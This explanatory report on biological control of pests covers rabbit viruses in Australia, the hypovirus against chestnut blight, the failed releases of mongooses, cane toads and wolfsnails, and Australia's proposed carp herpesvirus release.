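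The economic benefit has been large despite that loss. *Primary producers and threatened species get big lift from rabbit biocontrol* estimates that the two viruses brought Australian farming a gain of 81.8 billion Australian dollars over 60 years, and that the strains that arrived after 2014 will save another 4 billion over 30 years. The 60-year gain averages nearly $1.4 billion a year, while rabbits still cost farmers about $200 million a year. Like the estimates for the cassava mealybug, the 60-year figure depends on assumed losses without control.

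Conservation requires lower rabbit numbers than farming does. A farmer may accept a few rabbits in a paddock, but mulga seedlings may not survive them. Rabbits still threaten 322 nationally listed species, according to Orange City Life's *Australia failing to bring rabbits under control*, which summarises a 2026 government report card. The report card found little overall change in rabbit numbers in five years, although populations had grown in Victoria, Tasmania and the Australian Capital Territory.

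### The search for another agent

The Centre for Invasive Species Solutions, which coordinates the national research, expects to need a new agent every eight to ten years. RHDV2 is one candidate. *Age and Infectious Dose Significantly Affect Disease Progression after RHDV2 Infection* reports that an Australian strain killed every infected laboratory rabbit, at both five and eleven weeks old. Earlier studies found mortality from 0 to 100%, so the result may not hold for other strains or for wild rabbits.

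Scientists tried for 40 years to grow viruses such as RHDV outside an animal, but until recently they could grow RHDV only in live rabbits. *New organoids boost pest rabbit control* (2023) describes how a CSIRO team grew it in organoids, tiny clusters of liver cells taken from culled wild rabbits and hares. The method should make it easier to look for strains that can get around existing immunity. In the study, the viruses did not multiply in organoids made from cat or mouse liver. Researchers are also considering genetic methods of control, such as spreading infertility, but these are further from use.

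The Australian government provided $2.6 million in 2026 for the first phase of research into new agents, but had not committed the money to finish it. Its wider programme against established pests had no continuing funding in the last federal budget, and a decision is due in 2027. K5 was released eight years after the collaboration began in 2009. If the new research takes as long, the next agent will be ready in about 2034.

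## Viruses that weaken chestnut blight: success in Europe, failure in North America

The fungus *Cryphonectria parasitica* causes chestnut blight, which killed almost every mature American chestnut in the first half of the 20th century. In Europe, a virus that infects the fungus has helped many chestnut trees survive since the 1950s. The virus slows the fungus's growth without killing it, which gives the tree time to heal. Biologists call this effect hypovirulence. American researchers imported virus-carrying strains of the fungus in 1969, but in most places the virus has not spread on its own.

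### The loss of the American chestnut

The fungus comes from Asia, where local chestnuts resist it. It enters a tree through a break in the bark and grows in the living layer underneath, producing a wound called a canker. Once a canker surrounds the stem, everything above it dies. The American Society for Microbiology's *Restoring the American Chestnut with a Virus and Biotechnology* (2020) explains that the roots survive because the fungus does not grow in soil. They send up new shoots, which usually catch the blight too.

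People first noticed chestnut blight in New York in 1904. According to *The Lesser Chestnut Weevil (Curculio sayi)*, more than 4 billion American chestnuts then grew across 800,000 square kilometres, and by 1960 the tree had almost vanished from the forest canopy. Today it survives mostly as shoots from old roots.

The fungus turned up in Genoa in 1938. For about two decades it did severe damage to the European chestnut as well.

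### Healing cankers in Italy

Europeans grow many of their chestnuts as coppice, cutting the trees back to stumps and harvesting the new shoots. The American Chestnut Foundation's *Newsletter* (2025) dates the first healing cankers on such shoots to 1951. The American Society for Microbiology gives the date as 1953 and credits Antonio Biraghi with discovering the virus in Italy. Biraghi had found the recovering trees, but researchers took more than 20 years to trace the recovery to a virus.

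In the 1960s, French researchers isolated weak strains of the fungus and placed them around the edges of growing cankers. The cankers soon stopped growing, and the researchers could then recover only weak strains from them, according to the University of Edinburgh. Between 1975 and 1977, researchers in Connecticut who had imported the French strains showed that the weakness could pass from one strain to another, along with double-stranded RNA that came from a virus. The weak strains in the French cankers could therefore have weakened the virulent ones instead of crowding them out. In 1992 Choi and Nuss confirmed that the virus caused the weakness by making a DNA copy of it and using the copy to weaken a virulent strain.

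### How the virus passes from one fungus to another

The virus, Cryphonectria hypovirus 1 (CHV1), lives only inside fungal cells. An infected fungus usually grows more slowly in bark and produces fewer spores. It also turns white instead of orange in laboratory culture, so researchers can easily identify infected samples.

The virus spreads to other trees in the fungus's asexual spores, but never in its sexual spores. Rain, insects or birds can carry the asexual spores. If one carrying the virus lands in an existing canker, it germinates and grows threads called hyphae, which can fuse with those of the strain already there and share their cell contents, including the virus. The resident strain then weakens too, and the tree may close the wound with new tissue.

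Fusion succeeds only between compatible strains. When incompatible hyphae meet, the cells in contact die, which usually stops the virus from crossing. At least six genes control compatibility, each with two variants, and two strains are fully compatible only if they match at all six. Six genes give 2⁶ = 64 compatibility types. If all 64 were equally common, a spore carrying the virus would have a 1 in 64 chance of landing on a fully compatible strain.

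Sexual reproduction makes the problem worse. The six genes are inherited independently, so two parents that differ at all of them can produce offspring of all 64 types, and none of those offspring inherits the virus.

The virus can sometimes cross this barrier. *Regulated cell death in fungi from a comparative immunology perspective* reports that a mismatch at any one of five of the genes restricts the virus, but some mismatches restrict it more than others. This may be why the American Society for Microbiology counts five genes and a 1 in 32 chance of a match. There are actually more than 64 types, since researchers have now described European types numbered up to 74.

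### Compatibility types and control in Europe

Prospero, Schwarz and colleagues tested how well the virus spreads in six European coppices where it was already established (*Testing the efficiency of natural hypovirulence for biological control of chestnut blight*, 2026). In August 2014 they inoculated healthy shoots with virus-free strains of the fungus that were genetically distinguishable from those already at each site. They then sampled the cankers for 26 months to see whether the local virus would infect the introduced strains.

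| Site | Compatibility types present | Existing cankers with the virus, 2014 | Test cankers infected by October 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contone, Switzerland | 8–16 | 57.7% | 69.2% |
| Orselina, Switzerland | 8–16 | 75.0% | 64.1% |
| Kašt, Croatia | 8–16 | 38.5% | 86.1% |
| Ozalj, Croatia | 8–16 | 33.3% | 74.2% |
| Kalishte, North Macedonia | 1 | 46.5% | 87.5% |
| Smolare, North Macedonia | 1 | 25.8% | 31.8% |

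Even where several types were present, a few were very common. At Kašt, two types made up 42% and 24% of the fungus, so two strains picked at random would be the same type at least 23% of the time.

The virus clearly helped in Switzerland and North Macedonia, where cankers with the virus ended up smaller than those without it, but not in Croatia. Across all the sites, about 40% of cankers with the virus had stopped growing, compared with 9% of those without it.

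By the end, the virus had infected more cankers at every site than laboratory transmission rates predicted, partly because new strains, some carrying the virus, kept moving into the cankers. But the comparison probably exaggerates how weak the barriers are in the field. The researchers counted a canker as infected from the first time they found the virus in it, so the observed rates could only rise while the predicted rates stayed fixed. The experiment also used types already present locally or nearby, and Prospero and colleagues warn against applying the result to genetically distant types from other continents.

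Most of Europe's success came without deliberate releases. *Risk assessment and reduction options for Cryphonectria parasitica in the EU* (2016) found hypovirulence spreading naturally through almost the whole range of the European chestnut. Releases have also worked well in favourable conditions. *Hypovirulence-Based Biocontrol*, a 2026 review, reports that 90 to 94% of treated cankers had healed after a year in Portuguese orchards dominated by one compatibility type.

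The virus is more common in some places than others, though. *Genetic and Phenotypic Characterization of Cryphonectria hypovirus 1 from Eurasian Georgia* found it in 20 to 30% of samples at three places in Georgia and in no samples from the east of the country. It can also become scarce again. Researchers who returned to Buje, in Croatia, found no virus-carrying strains where earlier studies had found some.

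### West Salem and other American trials

The largest of these American trials was in a stand of more than 4,000 American chestnuts at West Salem, in western Wisconsin. Researchers treated cankers there by hand from 1992 to 1997 and from 2004 to 2014 (Jarosz, Double and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluation of Two Decades of Cryphonectria parasitica Hypovirus Introduction*). In the part of the stand where the disease was oldest, the share of treated cankers that yielded the virus rose from 55% in 1994 to 86% in 2014. The share rose from 29% to 72% among new cankers on the same trees, and from 15% to 84% among cankers on other trees.

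The virus therefore spread well beyond the treated cankers and became as common as it is in many European woods. But this took 17 years of treatment in a single stand, which would be impractical across the chestnut's former range. The figures also do not measure how many trees the virus saved, since a canker can keep growing after the virus infects it.

In Connecticut, researchers planted American chestnuts at Lockwood Farm in 1976 and began treating their cankers two years later with a mixture of virus-carrying strains of the blight fungus. The virus was still there in 2025, and many of the trees had only superficial cankers. But NIMSS's *SAES-422 Multistate Research Activity Accomplishments Report* (2025), a summary of American chestnut research, notes that most of the infected cankers were on moderately blighted trees. Some of the largest and healthiest trees had neither the virus nor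 any blight fungus that researchers could isolate. Researchers repeatedly found a different fungus in those trees, so something other than the virus may have kept them healthy.

The virus has also persisted for decades in a Virginia forest, but keeping it alive at a treated site is much easier than getting it to spread through wild forest. The American Chestnut Foundation's *Chestnut Chat* (2021) includes the answer "No, not really" to the question of whether hypovirulence was spreading naturally in American chestnuts.

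### Why the results differed

The usual explanation for the virus's poor spread in North America is that the fungus has more compatibility types there. The University of Edinburgh and NIMSS both cite this as a reason, but neither gives a count to compare with the 1 to 16 types at the European sites. Laboratory tests leave little doubt that incompatibility blocks the virus, but it is less certain that incompatibility explains most of the difference between the continents. The two North Macedonian sites each had only one type, yet the virus infected 87.5% of test cankers at one and 31.8% at the other, Smolare. Smolare also had the least virus at the start, so the local supply of infected spores probably matters a great deal.

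The choice of virus may have contributed to the failure in North America. Nathaniel Westrick of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station argued at a 2025 meeting that American researchers had used severe strains, which left the fungus barely able to reproduce. Because the virus travels in the fungus's spores, a severe strain limits its own spread, as myxoma virus does when it kills rabbits too quickly. Milder strains dominate in Europe, and Prospero and colleagues also recommend a virus that slows cankers without stopping spore production. The reasoning is persuasive, but testing it well would require releasing mild and severe strains in similar American forests and following the untreated trees.

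American chestnuts are also more susceptible to the blight than European ones. *Regional Variability of Chestnut (Castanea sativa) Tolerance Toward Blight Disease* (2024) attributes Europe's recovery to both the virus and a more tolerant tree. The virus slows a canker but doesn't always stop it, so it has to arrive before the canker surrounds the stem, and a tree's tolerance could give it more time. But tolerance cannot be the whole explanation, because European chestnuts suffered badly before the virus spread, and virus-free cankers in the European experiment still grew by an average of 16 centimetres a year.

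Westrick's last explanation is that people manage the trees differently. European chestnuts often stand in orchards or coppices, where treating as few as 10% of stands can be enough for the virus to spread. American chestnuts are mostly wild and scattered. This explanation seems plausible, but the effect of management is hard to isolate because the trees, the fungus and the virus strains also differ between the continents.

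Incompatibility has the best experimental support of the four explanations, but it probably did not cause the American failure on its own. The comparison with Europe is also uneven, because the European record is mainly of viruses spreading naturally, while the American record is mainly of deliberate releases.

### Engineered donor strains

Zhang and Nuss (2016), in *Engineering super mycovirus donor strains of chestnut blight fungus by systematic disruption*, tried to get around the compatibility barrier by disabling the genes behind it. They disrupted four of the six genes in a strain of the fungus. Of the remaining two, only *vic2* still restricted the virus, so they made two donor strains, one with each variant of *vic2*. A mixture of the two could in theory pass the virus to any of the 64 compatibility types.

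Kasson, Nuss and colleagues tested the mixture on natural cankers in a forest (*Enhanced hypovirus transmission by engineered super donor strains of the chestnut blight*, 2019). To apply it, researchers punch a hole in the canker, paint in a slurry of both strains and tape over the wound. The American Society for Microbiology reports that nearly 95% of the natural strains picked up the virus. After a year, cankers treated with the donor strains had grown less than those treated with ordinary virus-carrying strains, and fewer stems had died. But some cankers that had seemed under control at four months were growing again by twelve.

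Amy Metheny of West Virginia University led further field work in Savage River State Forest in Maryland, where she compared two virus strains and different ways of applying the donors. Punching holes worked best, and the milder European virus, Euro7, held cankers back better than EP713, the severe strain common in earlier American work. This suggests that researchers can use a milder virus and still control the treated canker, though it does not show that the virus would spread further by itself.

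Getting the virus to spread unaided remains the main difficulty. A wild strain that receives the virus from a donor keeps its own compatibility genes, so it faces the usual barriers to passing the virus to other strains. The donors could make each treatment more reliable, but someone may still have to treat the cankers one at a time.

### The state of the work in 2025 and 2026

The donor strains do not yet work on every type. NIMSS reports that the European types EU-65 to EU-74 cannot receive the virus from them. Some of these strains can pair with another type, EU-41, which probably carries both variants of *vic2*. Researchers hope to find out why by sequencing their genomes.

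The virus can also infect related fungi. The donor strains have passed it to *Endothia gyrosa*, which people often mistake for a mild blight infection. In *Transmission of Cryphonectria Hypovirus 1 (CHV1) to Cryphonectria radicalis*, researchers infected a European relative of the blight fungus, and its colonies became smaller. Both results suggest that host-range tests before a wide release should include other fungi, though neither shows harm in the wild.

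Widespread use of the donors in the United States would need federal approval. The American Chestnut Foundation reports that the Department of Agriculture is considering whether to keep regulating the donors' release. The department's inspection service, APHIS, has stopped regulating a chestnut engineered to tolerate the blight, but that decision does not cover the fungus.

A new project in Connecticut plans to use local strains of the fungus instead of engineered ones. Researchers plan to collect virulent fungus from local trees, infect it with the virus in West Virginia and return it to the same orchards to treat cankers. The infected strains should then match many of the local compatibility types. The team will also monitor whether the virus spreads to other trees. The project has $120,000 from the US Forest Service and $5,000 from the state chapter of The American Chestnut Foundation.

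Westrick thinks conditions for biological control have improved. Breeders now have partially resistant hybrid chestnuts, to which a weakened fungus might do little harm. Beech leaf disease is also opening forest canopies where chestnuts could grow.

In January 2025, Forest Research, a British government agency, began using the virus to treat infected trees in Jersey, where blight is already widespread. The agency is still working on the legal framework for a field trial in the United Kingdom.

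## Mongooses, cane toads and predatory snails: why generalist predators failed

People released the small Indian mongoose, the cane toad and the rosy wolfsnail to protect crops. All three are generalists that became common without clearly controlling the pests they were meant to eat. Mongooses and wolfsnails ate native animals instead, and cane toads poisoned native predators that tried to eat them.

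### Mongooses on the sugar islands

The small Indian mongoose (*Urva auropunctata*) is a carnivore native to an area from Iraq to Myanmar. Sugar growers in the Caribbean began importing it in 1870 to kill the rats that damaged their cane, and it reached Jamaica in 1872. *The globally invasive small Indian mongoose Urva auropunctata is likely to spread* dates its arrival in Hawaii to 1882 and in Fiji to 1883. *Modeling Mongoose Rabies in the Caribbean* counts 29 Caribbean islands where it was introduced.

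Mongooses hunt by day and rats are mostly active at night, so they often didn't encounter each other. According to *Unraveling the Gut Microbiome of the Invasive Small Indian Mongoose*, growers gradually lost confidence in the mongoose and came to see it as a pest that killed poultry and wildlife. Their change of opinion is weak evidence of how many rats the mongooses killed, but they would probably have noticed if their losses to rats had stopped. St Kitts, which received its first mongooses in 1884, now has an estimated 45,000.

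In Jamaica, people noticed a steep decline in native animals within ten years after mongooses were introduced. Most early accounts are anecdotal, so Morley and Winder (2013), in *The Effect of the Small Indian Mongoose (Urva auropunctatus)*, compared 16 small islands in Fiji, half of them with mongooses. They recorded 9,055 birds of 45 species and concluded that mongooses had reduced the numbers of three species that live on the ground or at the water's edge: a rail, a duck and a swamphen. The comparison took account of habitat, but it could not measure the loss of any bird that had vanished from all 16 islands.

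Mongoose population growth is better documented on the Japanese island of Amami-Oshima, where people released 30 mongooses in 1979 to control the habu, a venomous pit viper. *Evaluating the “recovery level” of endangered species without prior information* estimates that there were 5,400 to 6,800 mongooses by 2000, so the population grew by almost 30% a year. It is unclear whether the mongooses reduced the number of vipers. Seven native vertebrate species became scarcer near the release points, where mongooses were most common, probably because the mongooses ate them.

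Mongooses also spread disease. *Home range overlap between small Indian mongooses and free roaming domestic dogs* describes them as the main wild carriers of rabies in Puerto Rico, Grenada, Hispaniola and Cuba. They account for more than 45% of reported rabies cases in Puerto Rico.

### The cane toad in Queensland

The cane toad (*Rhinella marina*) is a large, poisonous toad from Central and South America. Sugar growers took it to Puerto Rico in the 1920s to eat insect pests, and in 1932 people moved 150 toads from there to Hawaii. In 1935, the Queensland government entomologist Reg Mungomery collected some of their descendants to use against two beetles whose larvae eat the roots of sugar cane. EBSCO's *Cane Toads in Australia* says he caught 102 toads, while *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations* says 101. The toads bred quickly at an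 experimental farm, and in mid-August Mungomery released 2,400 around Gordonvale.

People were promoting the toad as a success in Puerto Rico, according to the student magazine BlueSci. But nobody had studied whether it could control the Australian beetles or what else it might harm. Several scientists raised these concerns, and in December 1935 the federal government banned further releases. It lifted the ban nine months later, after sugar growers and the Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations lobbied against it.

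The beetles were largely out of the toads' reach, because the adults feed on leaves well above the ground and the larvae live in the soil. The beetles are also native to Australia, so the usual premise of enemy release did not apply. Their natural enemies were already there, and the toads may have removed some of those enemies.

Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020), in *A famous failure*, found that sugar production did not rise significantly after the toads' release. They suggest that the toads ate ants and poisoned monitor lizards, both of which prey on the beetles. The toads may also have increased the number of rodents, which eat cane and can eat toads without ill effect. These explanations are plausible, but production figures cannot show how much each contributed. The figures are also an indirect measure of beetle numbers, because weather and farming methods also affect sugar production.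 Even so, they show no sign of the benefit growers had expected.

The toads now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres of Australia. They mainly harm large predators that eat frogs and have no resistance to their poison. *Choose your meals carefully* reports that the yellow-spotted monitor, a large lizard, declined by more than 90%. The northern quoll, a small carnivorous marsupial, is also at risk. According to Live Science's *Everyone Agreed*, the first survey of the toads' effects on Australian wildlife appeared only in 1975, 40 years after the release.

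### How the toads and their predators have changed

Cane toads at the western edge of their Australian range travel much farther than those in areas they colonised long ago. In Hawaii, where toads have lived since 1932, they move relatively little. Piper Lab, a research group at the University of Melbourne, attributes the accelerating Australian advance to natural selection. The fastest toads reach new areas first and breed with each other, so their offspring tend to be fast too.

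The toads also moved from the mild, wet Queensland coast into much hotter and drier country. *The thermal dependency of locomotor performance evolves rapidly within an invasive species* reports that the effect of temperature on how well toads move changed between Queensland and Western Australia. *Skin resistance to water gain and loss has changed in cane toads* reports a change in how readily water passes through their skin. Because of these changes, a study of toads in Hawaii in 1935 to assess the introduction might have underestimated both how far they would spread and where they could live.

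Some native predators have coped with cane toads better than others. Lace monitors decline when the toads first arrive but remain common in many places that toads colonised long ago, whereas yellow-spotted monitors are still rare in those places. Crows and kites flip toads over to avoid the poison glands. Rakali, native water rats, cut out the edible organs and leave the toxic parts. BlueSci reports that 75% of the carcasses left by rakali came from the largest 3% of toads. These habits help the predators survive but have not stopped the toads from spreading.

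People have had little success either. *An Efficient Method for the Euthanasia of Cane Toads (Rhinella marina)* reports that Australian governments spent more than 17 million Australian dollars on research in the 20 years to 2011 without finding an effective way to limit the toads' spread or impact. Volunteers collect and kill toads, but *Methods for invasive species control are transferable across invaded areas* explains that removing adults alone has little effect. A clutch can contain 40,000 eggs, so a few females that volunteers miss can replace many of the toads they catch.

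Combining the removal of adult toads with measures against eggs and tadpoles is more promising. Researchers have studied chemicals that suppress tadpole growth or survival, and genetically engineered viruses. *Mechanisms, costs, and carry‐over effects of cannibal‐induced developmental plasticity* describes how the tadpoles eat eggs and hatchlings of their own species. This already limits their numbers in some ponds, but evidently not enough to control the toads.

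### The rosy wolfsnail in Hawaii

The giant African snail (*Lissachatina fulica*) reached Hawaii in 1936 and became a serious agricultural pest. In wet lowlands on Oahu, its density reached an estimated 600,000 to 800,000 snails per hectare. A search for its natural enemies began in 1947, led by the Pacific Science Board of the US National Research Council, Hawaii's Board of Agriculture and Forestry and the sugar planters' association.

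Malacologists, who study molluscs, objected from the start. They predicted that predatory snails would destroy native snails and fail to control the giant African snail (Christensen, Cowie and colleagues, *Biological Control of Pest Non-Marine Molluscs*, 2021). The programme nevertheless released 17 predatory species. The best known is the rosy wolfsnail (*Euglandina rosea*), a fast-moving predator from the south-eastern United States. Taxonomists have since found that the snails released under this name belonged to at least two species.

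In 1955 the Board released 616 wolfsnails at three sites on Oahu. Within three years workers had collected 12,000 there and used them to start populations elsewhere on Oahu and on other islands. Officials later exported wolfsnails across the Pacific. Most of the evidence for these decisions was that wolfsnails would eat giant African snails and that fewer small ones remained where wolfsnails had become common.

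That was not enough to show control, because researchers had not compared these places with suitable sites that had no wolfsnails, and numbers of giant African snails often fall a few years after an invasion for other reasons. On Moorea, in French Polynesia, they collapsed in 1978, a year after the wolfsnail's release, but they also collapsed in areas that no wolfsnail had reached. Numbers fell in a similar way on several islands without wolfsnails. Disease may be one cause. The wolfsnail may have eaten many giant African snails, but there is no good evidence that it brought them under lasting control.

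Hawaii once had more than 750 native species of land snails, and only about 290 are known to survive. The wolfsnail was one cause of the losses, along with habitat loss, rats and shell collectors. Its role is clearer for Hawaii's tree snails. They take three to five years to mature and have only about seven young a year, so even a small increase in deaths can wipe out a population.

### How Partula disappeared

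The strongest evidence against the wolfsnail comes from the *Partula* tree snails of French Polynesia's Society Islands. The giant African snail escaped from a snail farm on Tahiti in 1967. On the advice of the South Pacific Commission, a regional body, the wolfsnail was introduced to Tahiti in 1974 and Moorea in 1977. Nobody monitored either release, and the first survey came only in 1980.

By 1986 researchers could find only two *Partula* species on Moorea, both in a single valley, and six months later those were gone too. Gerlach (2026), in *Extinction accounts*, concludes that at least 39 of the islands' 51 *Partula* species did not survive the wolfsnail in the wild. Ten of those 39 survive in captivity.

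A wolfsnail can eat 45 to 52 *Partula*-sized snails a year. On the island of Raiatea in 1992, there were about 3,000 wolfsnails per hectare. Gerlach calculates that they would have eaten at least 45,450 *Partula* per hectare each year, or about 15 per wolfsnail, a third of what each could eat. Even that total exceeds the highest *Partula* density recorded before the invasion, which was 36,667 per hectare. The comparison is rough because it leaves out births, but it is consistent with field records. In valley after valley, *Partula* disappeared within about two years of the wolfsnail's arrival.

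Other causes do not explain this pattern. Islanders had made necklaces from *Partula* shells for decades, using about 250 in each. The biologist Henry Crampton collected 400,000 tree snails across the islands in the early 20th century. Local numbers may have fallen, especially on Huahine, but the snails remained abundant until the wolfsnail arrived. Necklace collectors mostly took adults, while wolfsnails ate snails of every age and hunted across whole valleys. When wolfsnails got into a fenced reserve on Moorea in the 1990s, they killed the captive-bred *Partula* inside.

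### The return of Partula

Zoos began releasing captive *Partula* without fences in 2015, attaching pots of snails to tree trunks. They marked the shells with paint, so any unmarked snail that researchers found later had to be wild-born. *Re-establishment of Partula tohiveana tree snails in French Polynesia* (Gerlach, Aberdeen and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for a species whose captive population had once fallen to four snails.

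Researchers lost track of most of the released snails and found 9 to 39% of them dead within a year. But the team found a wild-born adult in 2018, and a group of four wild-born adults and 13 young in September 2024. A year later they found another wild-born snail 10 metres outside the release site. The species is no longer extinct in the wild, though 17 snails are a very small population, and Gerlach and colleagues call the discovery only a first step. London Zoo (2024) put the 2024 releases of all *Partula* species at more than 6,000 snails. The Wildlife Society reports that the 2025 release, on four islands, was the largest so far.

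Since 2004, surveys have also found small native populations that survived the invasion in dozens of valleys on Tahiti and Moorea. Some live high in trees, where wolfsnails rarely hunt, and some breed unusually fast for *Partula*. Wolfsnails have become much scarcer since the 1990s, and Gerlach thinks there are now too few to eliminate the survivors. Their future is still uncertain, because *Partula* numbers fell at three monitored sites when wolfsnails returned, and a second predator, the New Guinea flatworm (*Platydemus manokwari*), has since reached the islands.

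### Why alternative prey makes a generalist dangerous

A specialist declines along with its prey, as the vedalia beetle did in California. A generalist can switch to other food, so its numbers may stay high while one of its prey species disappears. A fast-breeding pest can help feed a predator that is wiping out rare native animals.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without predators a native snail population would grow by 20% a year and a pest snail population would quadruple each year. If a generalist predator kills 70% of each species every year, the native population shrinks by 64% a year (1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36), while the pest population still grows by 20% (4 × 0.3 = 1.2).

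| Years after the predator arrives | Native snails | Pest snails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,600 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 1,296 | 14,400 |
| 5 | 60 | 24,883 |

If the predator ate only the native snail, it would run short of food within a year or two. Once it killed less than about 17% of the native snails a year, their numbers would start to rise again. In the example, the pest keeps the predator fed, so the native snails never recover.

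The example assumes that the predator kills the same share of native snails however rare they are. Some generalists ignore a prey species once it becomes hard to find, which can save it. Wolfsnails are less likely to ignore rare prey because they hunt by following slime trails, which can lead them to scattered survivors. They eventually declined on the Society Islands, probably because they had eaten so much of their prey, but by then most *Partula* species had disappeared.

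Native snails were also easier prey. Wolfsnails hunt most efficiently when their prey's shell is between 4.5 and 25 millimetres long. Nearly all of Raiatea's tree snails were in that range, whereas an adult giant African snail is several times too big. In Hawaii the giant African snail lives almost entirely below 500 metres, but wolfsnails climb much higher, into the forests where many of the remaining native snails live.

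Native snails that evolved alongside other predatory snails, as on islands in the western Indian Ocean, breed faster and have some defences. They seem to have coped better with the wolfsnail, although Christensen and colleagues still list it as the probable main cause of extinctions on Mauritius and Rodrigues.

Mongooses likewise eat many kinds of animals, so a shortage of rats would not have starved them. Cane toads can live on ants and other insects even if they catch no cane beetles. This other prey mainly explains why the toads remained so common, but their poison did the worst damage to native wildlife.

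### The defence that biological control has changed

Supporters of biological control often reply that these cases reflect outdated practice. They point out that none of the three predators was a specialist that had evolved with its target, that nobody tested them properly for harm to other species, and that modern host-range tests would have rejected all three. This largely explains why so much went wrong. Even without tests, it was obvious that mongooses, toads and wolfsnails would eat many kinds of animals.

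The lack of shared evolution between predator and pest explains these failures less well. The cactus moth and myxoma virus had not evolved with their targets either, and both worked in Australia. It probably matters more that they attacked far fewer kinds of Australian species than the cane toad does.

Christensen and colleagues show that trained entomologists released the predatory snails in Hawaii under a regulatory system that had existed since 1944. A government entomologist also brought the cane toad to Queensland. These cases contradict another version of the defence, which blames untrained people acting without state supervision. In both places scientists warned of the dangers in advance, but the authorities went ahead. Better tests would have helped only if officials had been willing to act on the results.

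The use of generalists against snails continued after the early programmes. Wolfsnails were exported into the 1990s, long after malacologists had described the damage in Hawaii. Samoa's agriculture ministry released the New Guinea flatworm between 1996 and 2001, after the first international guidelines for releasing biological control agents appeared in 1995. This flatworm eats many kinds of snails and has destroyed most of the native *Mandarina* snails on the main island of Japan's Ogasawara group. The Solomon Islands' biosecurity agency was still promoting it against the giant African snail in 2016. Christensen and colleagues, who are malacologists, accept that biological control can be safe when the agent has a narrow diet, but they object that people working on snails have often not used such agents.

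Even researchers who look for a specialist can make basic mistakes. In 2000, researchers released a parasitic fly in South Australia to control a Mediterranean snail, after judging that the fly was specific enough. They later discovered that they had misidentified the fly and that it came from France, while the snails came from Morocco or the Iberian Peninsula. Nearly two decades after the release, researchers concluded that the fly had failed to control the snail.

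Tests of an agent's diet can miss other kinds of harm. Feeding trials with cane toads would have shown that the toads eat ants, but not that monitor lizards would die from eating the toads. To find that out, someone would have had to offer toads to Australian predators before the release.

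## The proposal to release a herpesvirus against carp in Australia

Cane toads went from collection in Hawaii to release in Queensland in under a year. Australia has taken far longer to decide whether to release cyprinid herpesvirus 3, also called koi herpesvirus or the carp virus, to control common carp (*Cyprinus carpio*). The federal government funded an assessment in 2016, and supporters hoped for a release in 2018. Power FM's *Carp Virus Decision Delayed until 2028* (2026) reports that the final decision has been pushed back to 2028, with at least two more years of research to come.

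### Carp in the Murray–Darling basin

People brought carp to Australia in the mid-19th century, but the fish became a serious pest only after the 1960s, when a strain called Boolarra escaped from a fish farm in Victoria. Floods in the 1970s helped it spread. Carp now make up as much as 80 to 90% of the weight of fish in the Murray–Darling basin, Australia's largest river system, according to *The National Carp Control Program* (Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry, 2023).

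Adult carp suck up mud from the riverbed, filter out the food and eject the rest. This clouds the water, destroys plants and releases nutrients that can feed algal blooms. The Fisheries Research and Development Corporation (FRDC), a statutory body funded by the government and the fishing industry, led the assessment of the virus. FRDC's *The National Carp Control Plan* (2022) estimates that carp in eastern Australia weighed about 205,000 tonnes in total in the summer of 2017–18, though this figure is probably too low. Three flood years in a row could raise the total to just over 1 million tonnes.

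Studies from several continents suggest that carp begin to harm other fish at about 50 kilograms per hectare, water plants at 100 and water clarity at 150. The Murray and Murrumbidgee rivers held 100 to 500 kilograms of carp per hectare. The thresholds are rough, since nobody worked them out specifically for Australian rivers, where dams and pollution also do damage.

Fishing and trapping have not controlled carp for long over any large area. In Tasmania, a campaign of more than 20 years cleared one lake and nearly cleared another. VRFish's *The need to control carp in Australian waterways* (2026) mentions research into "daughterless" carp, which would have only male offspring. FRDC preferred another genetic method of producing males, which would take decades of breeding and stocking.

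### How the virus spreads and kills

The first recorded outbreaks of the virus were on fish farms in Germany and Israel in the mid-1990s. Michel, Fournier and colleagues (2010), in *Cyprinid Herpesvirus 3*, attribute the rapid spread that followed to the international fish trade and shows of koi, the ornamental form of carp. The virus now occurs in 33 countries, but nobody has released it to control carp. Its origin is unclear, though it may have circulated in wild carp before it reached the farms.

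The virus causes disease in common carp, koi and carp-goldfish hybrids. It destroys the gills and causes bleeding. In the laboratory, carp took up to 16 days to die. According to FRDC, the disease occurs at about 16 to 28°C.

Infected carp pass on the virus mainly by touching other carp. In one experiment, the water rarely held enough virus to infect a fish, even when diseased carp were kept in only 40 litres. Carp touch each other most when they gather to spawn in spring and early summer, so outbreaks should be seasonal and fairly local. A sudden die-off across the whole basin is therefore unlikely. But spreading the virus would take more work than spreading one carried by mosquitoes, because crews would have to put infected carp into each separate population, probably over two to three years.

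### The assessment from 2016 to 2022

The government committed 15.2 million Australian dollars, of which FRDC received just over $10 million. According to ARR.News' *The stink about releasing the carp virus* (2026), Barnaby Joyce, then a senior minister, was a prominent supporter. Government Career's *Carp plan caution urged* describes a 12-month extension in 2018 and another delay in 2020, which the government blamed on COVID-19. Laboratories secure enough to handle the carp virus had given priority to pandemic research.

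FRDC completed the National Carp Control Plan in September 2022, after 19 research projects and five planning studies. The plan concluded that the virus could probably reduce carp numbers and that the risks looked manageable in many places. It did not recommend a release, and concluded that several questions needed more research before ministers decided.

### Whether carp numbers would stay down

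FRDC's forecast came from four linked models of five river catchments. The first reconstructed water flow, temperature and flooding, mostly for 1990 to 2017. The second used this record to rate how well each stretch of water suited young and adult carp. The third used those ratings to estimate carp populations across six life stages, and the fourth simulated how the virus would spread through them.

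The models predicted a fall of 40 to 60% in most populations and 60 to 80% in those that recover less easily, for example during drought. The effect could last at least ten years. A 60% cut would bring carp below 100 kilograms per hectare only where they started below 250, and a 40% cut only where they started below about 167. FRDC therefore suggests heavy fishing before the release in the most crowded rivers, but has not worked out how much fishing that would take.

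The survivors could quickly replace the dead. *Biocontrol of Carp* (Boutier, Donohoe and colleagues, 2019) reports that a female lays 100,000 to 200,000 eggs per kilogram of her weight, and argues that the Australian plan had no workable way to stop the population from recovering. FRDC's answer depends on latent infection, in which the virus lies dormant in fish that survive the disease. In the model, the virus becomes active again when conditions suit it, and these fish infect others. After the first few years, the virus would kill mostly young carp, which would keep the population from growing back. Without this reactivation, the model shows one large die-off and a rapid recovery.

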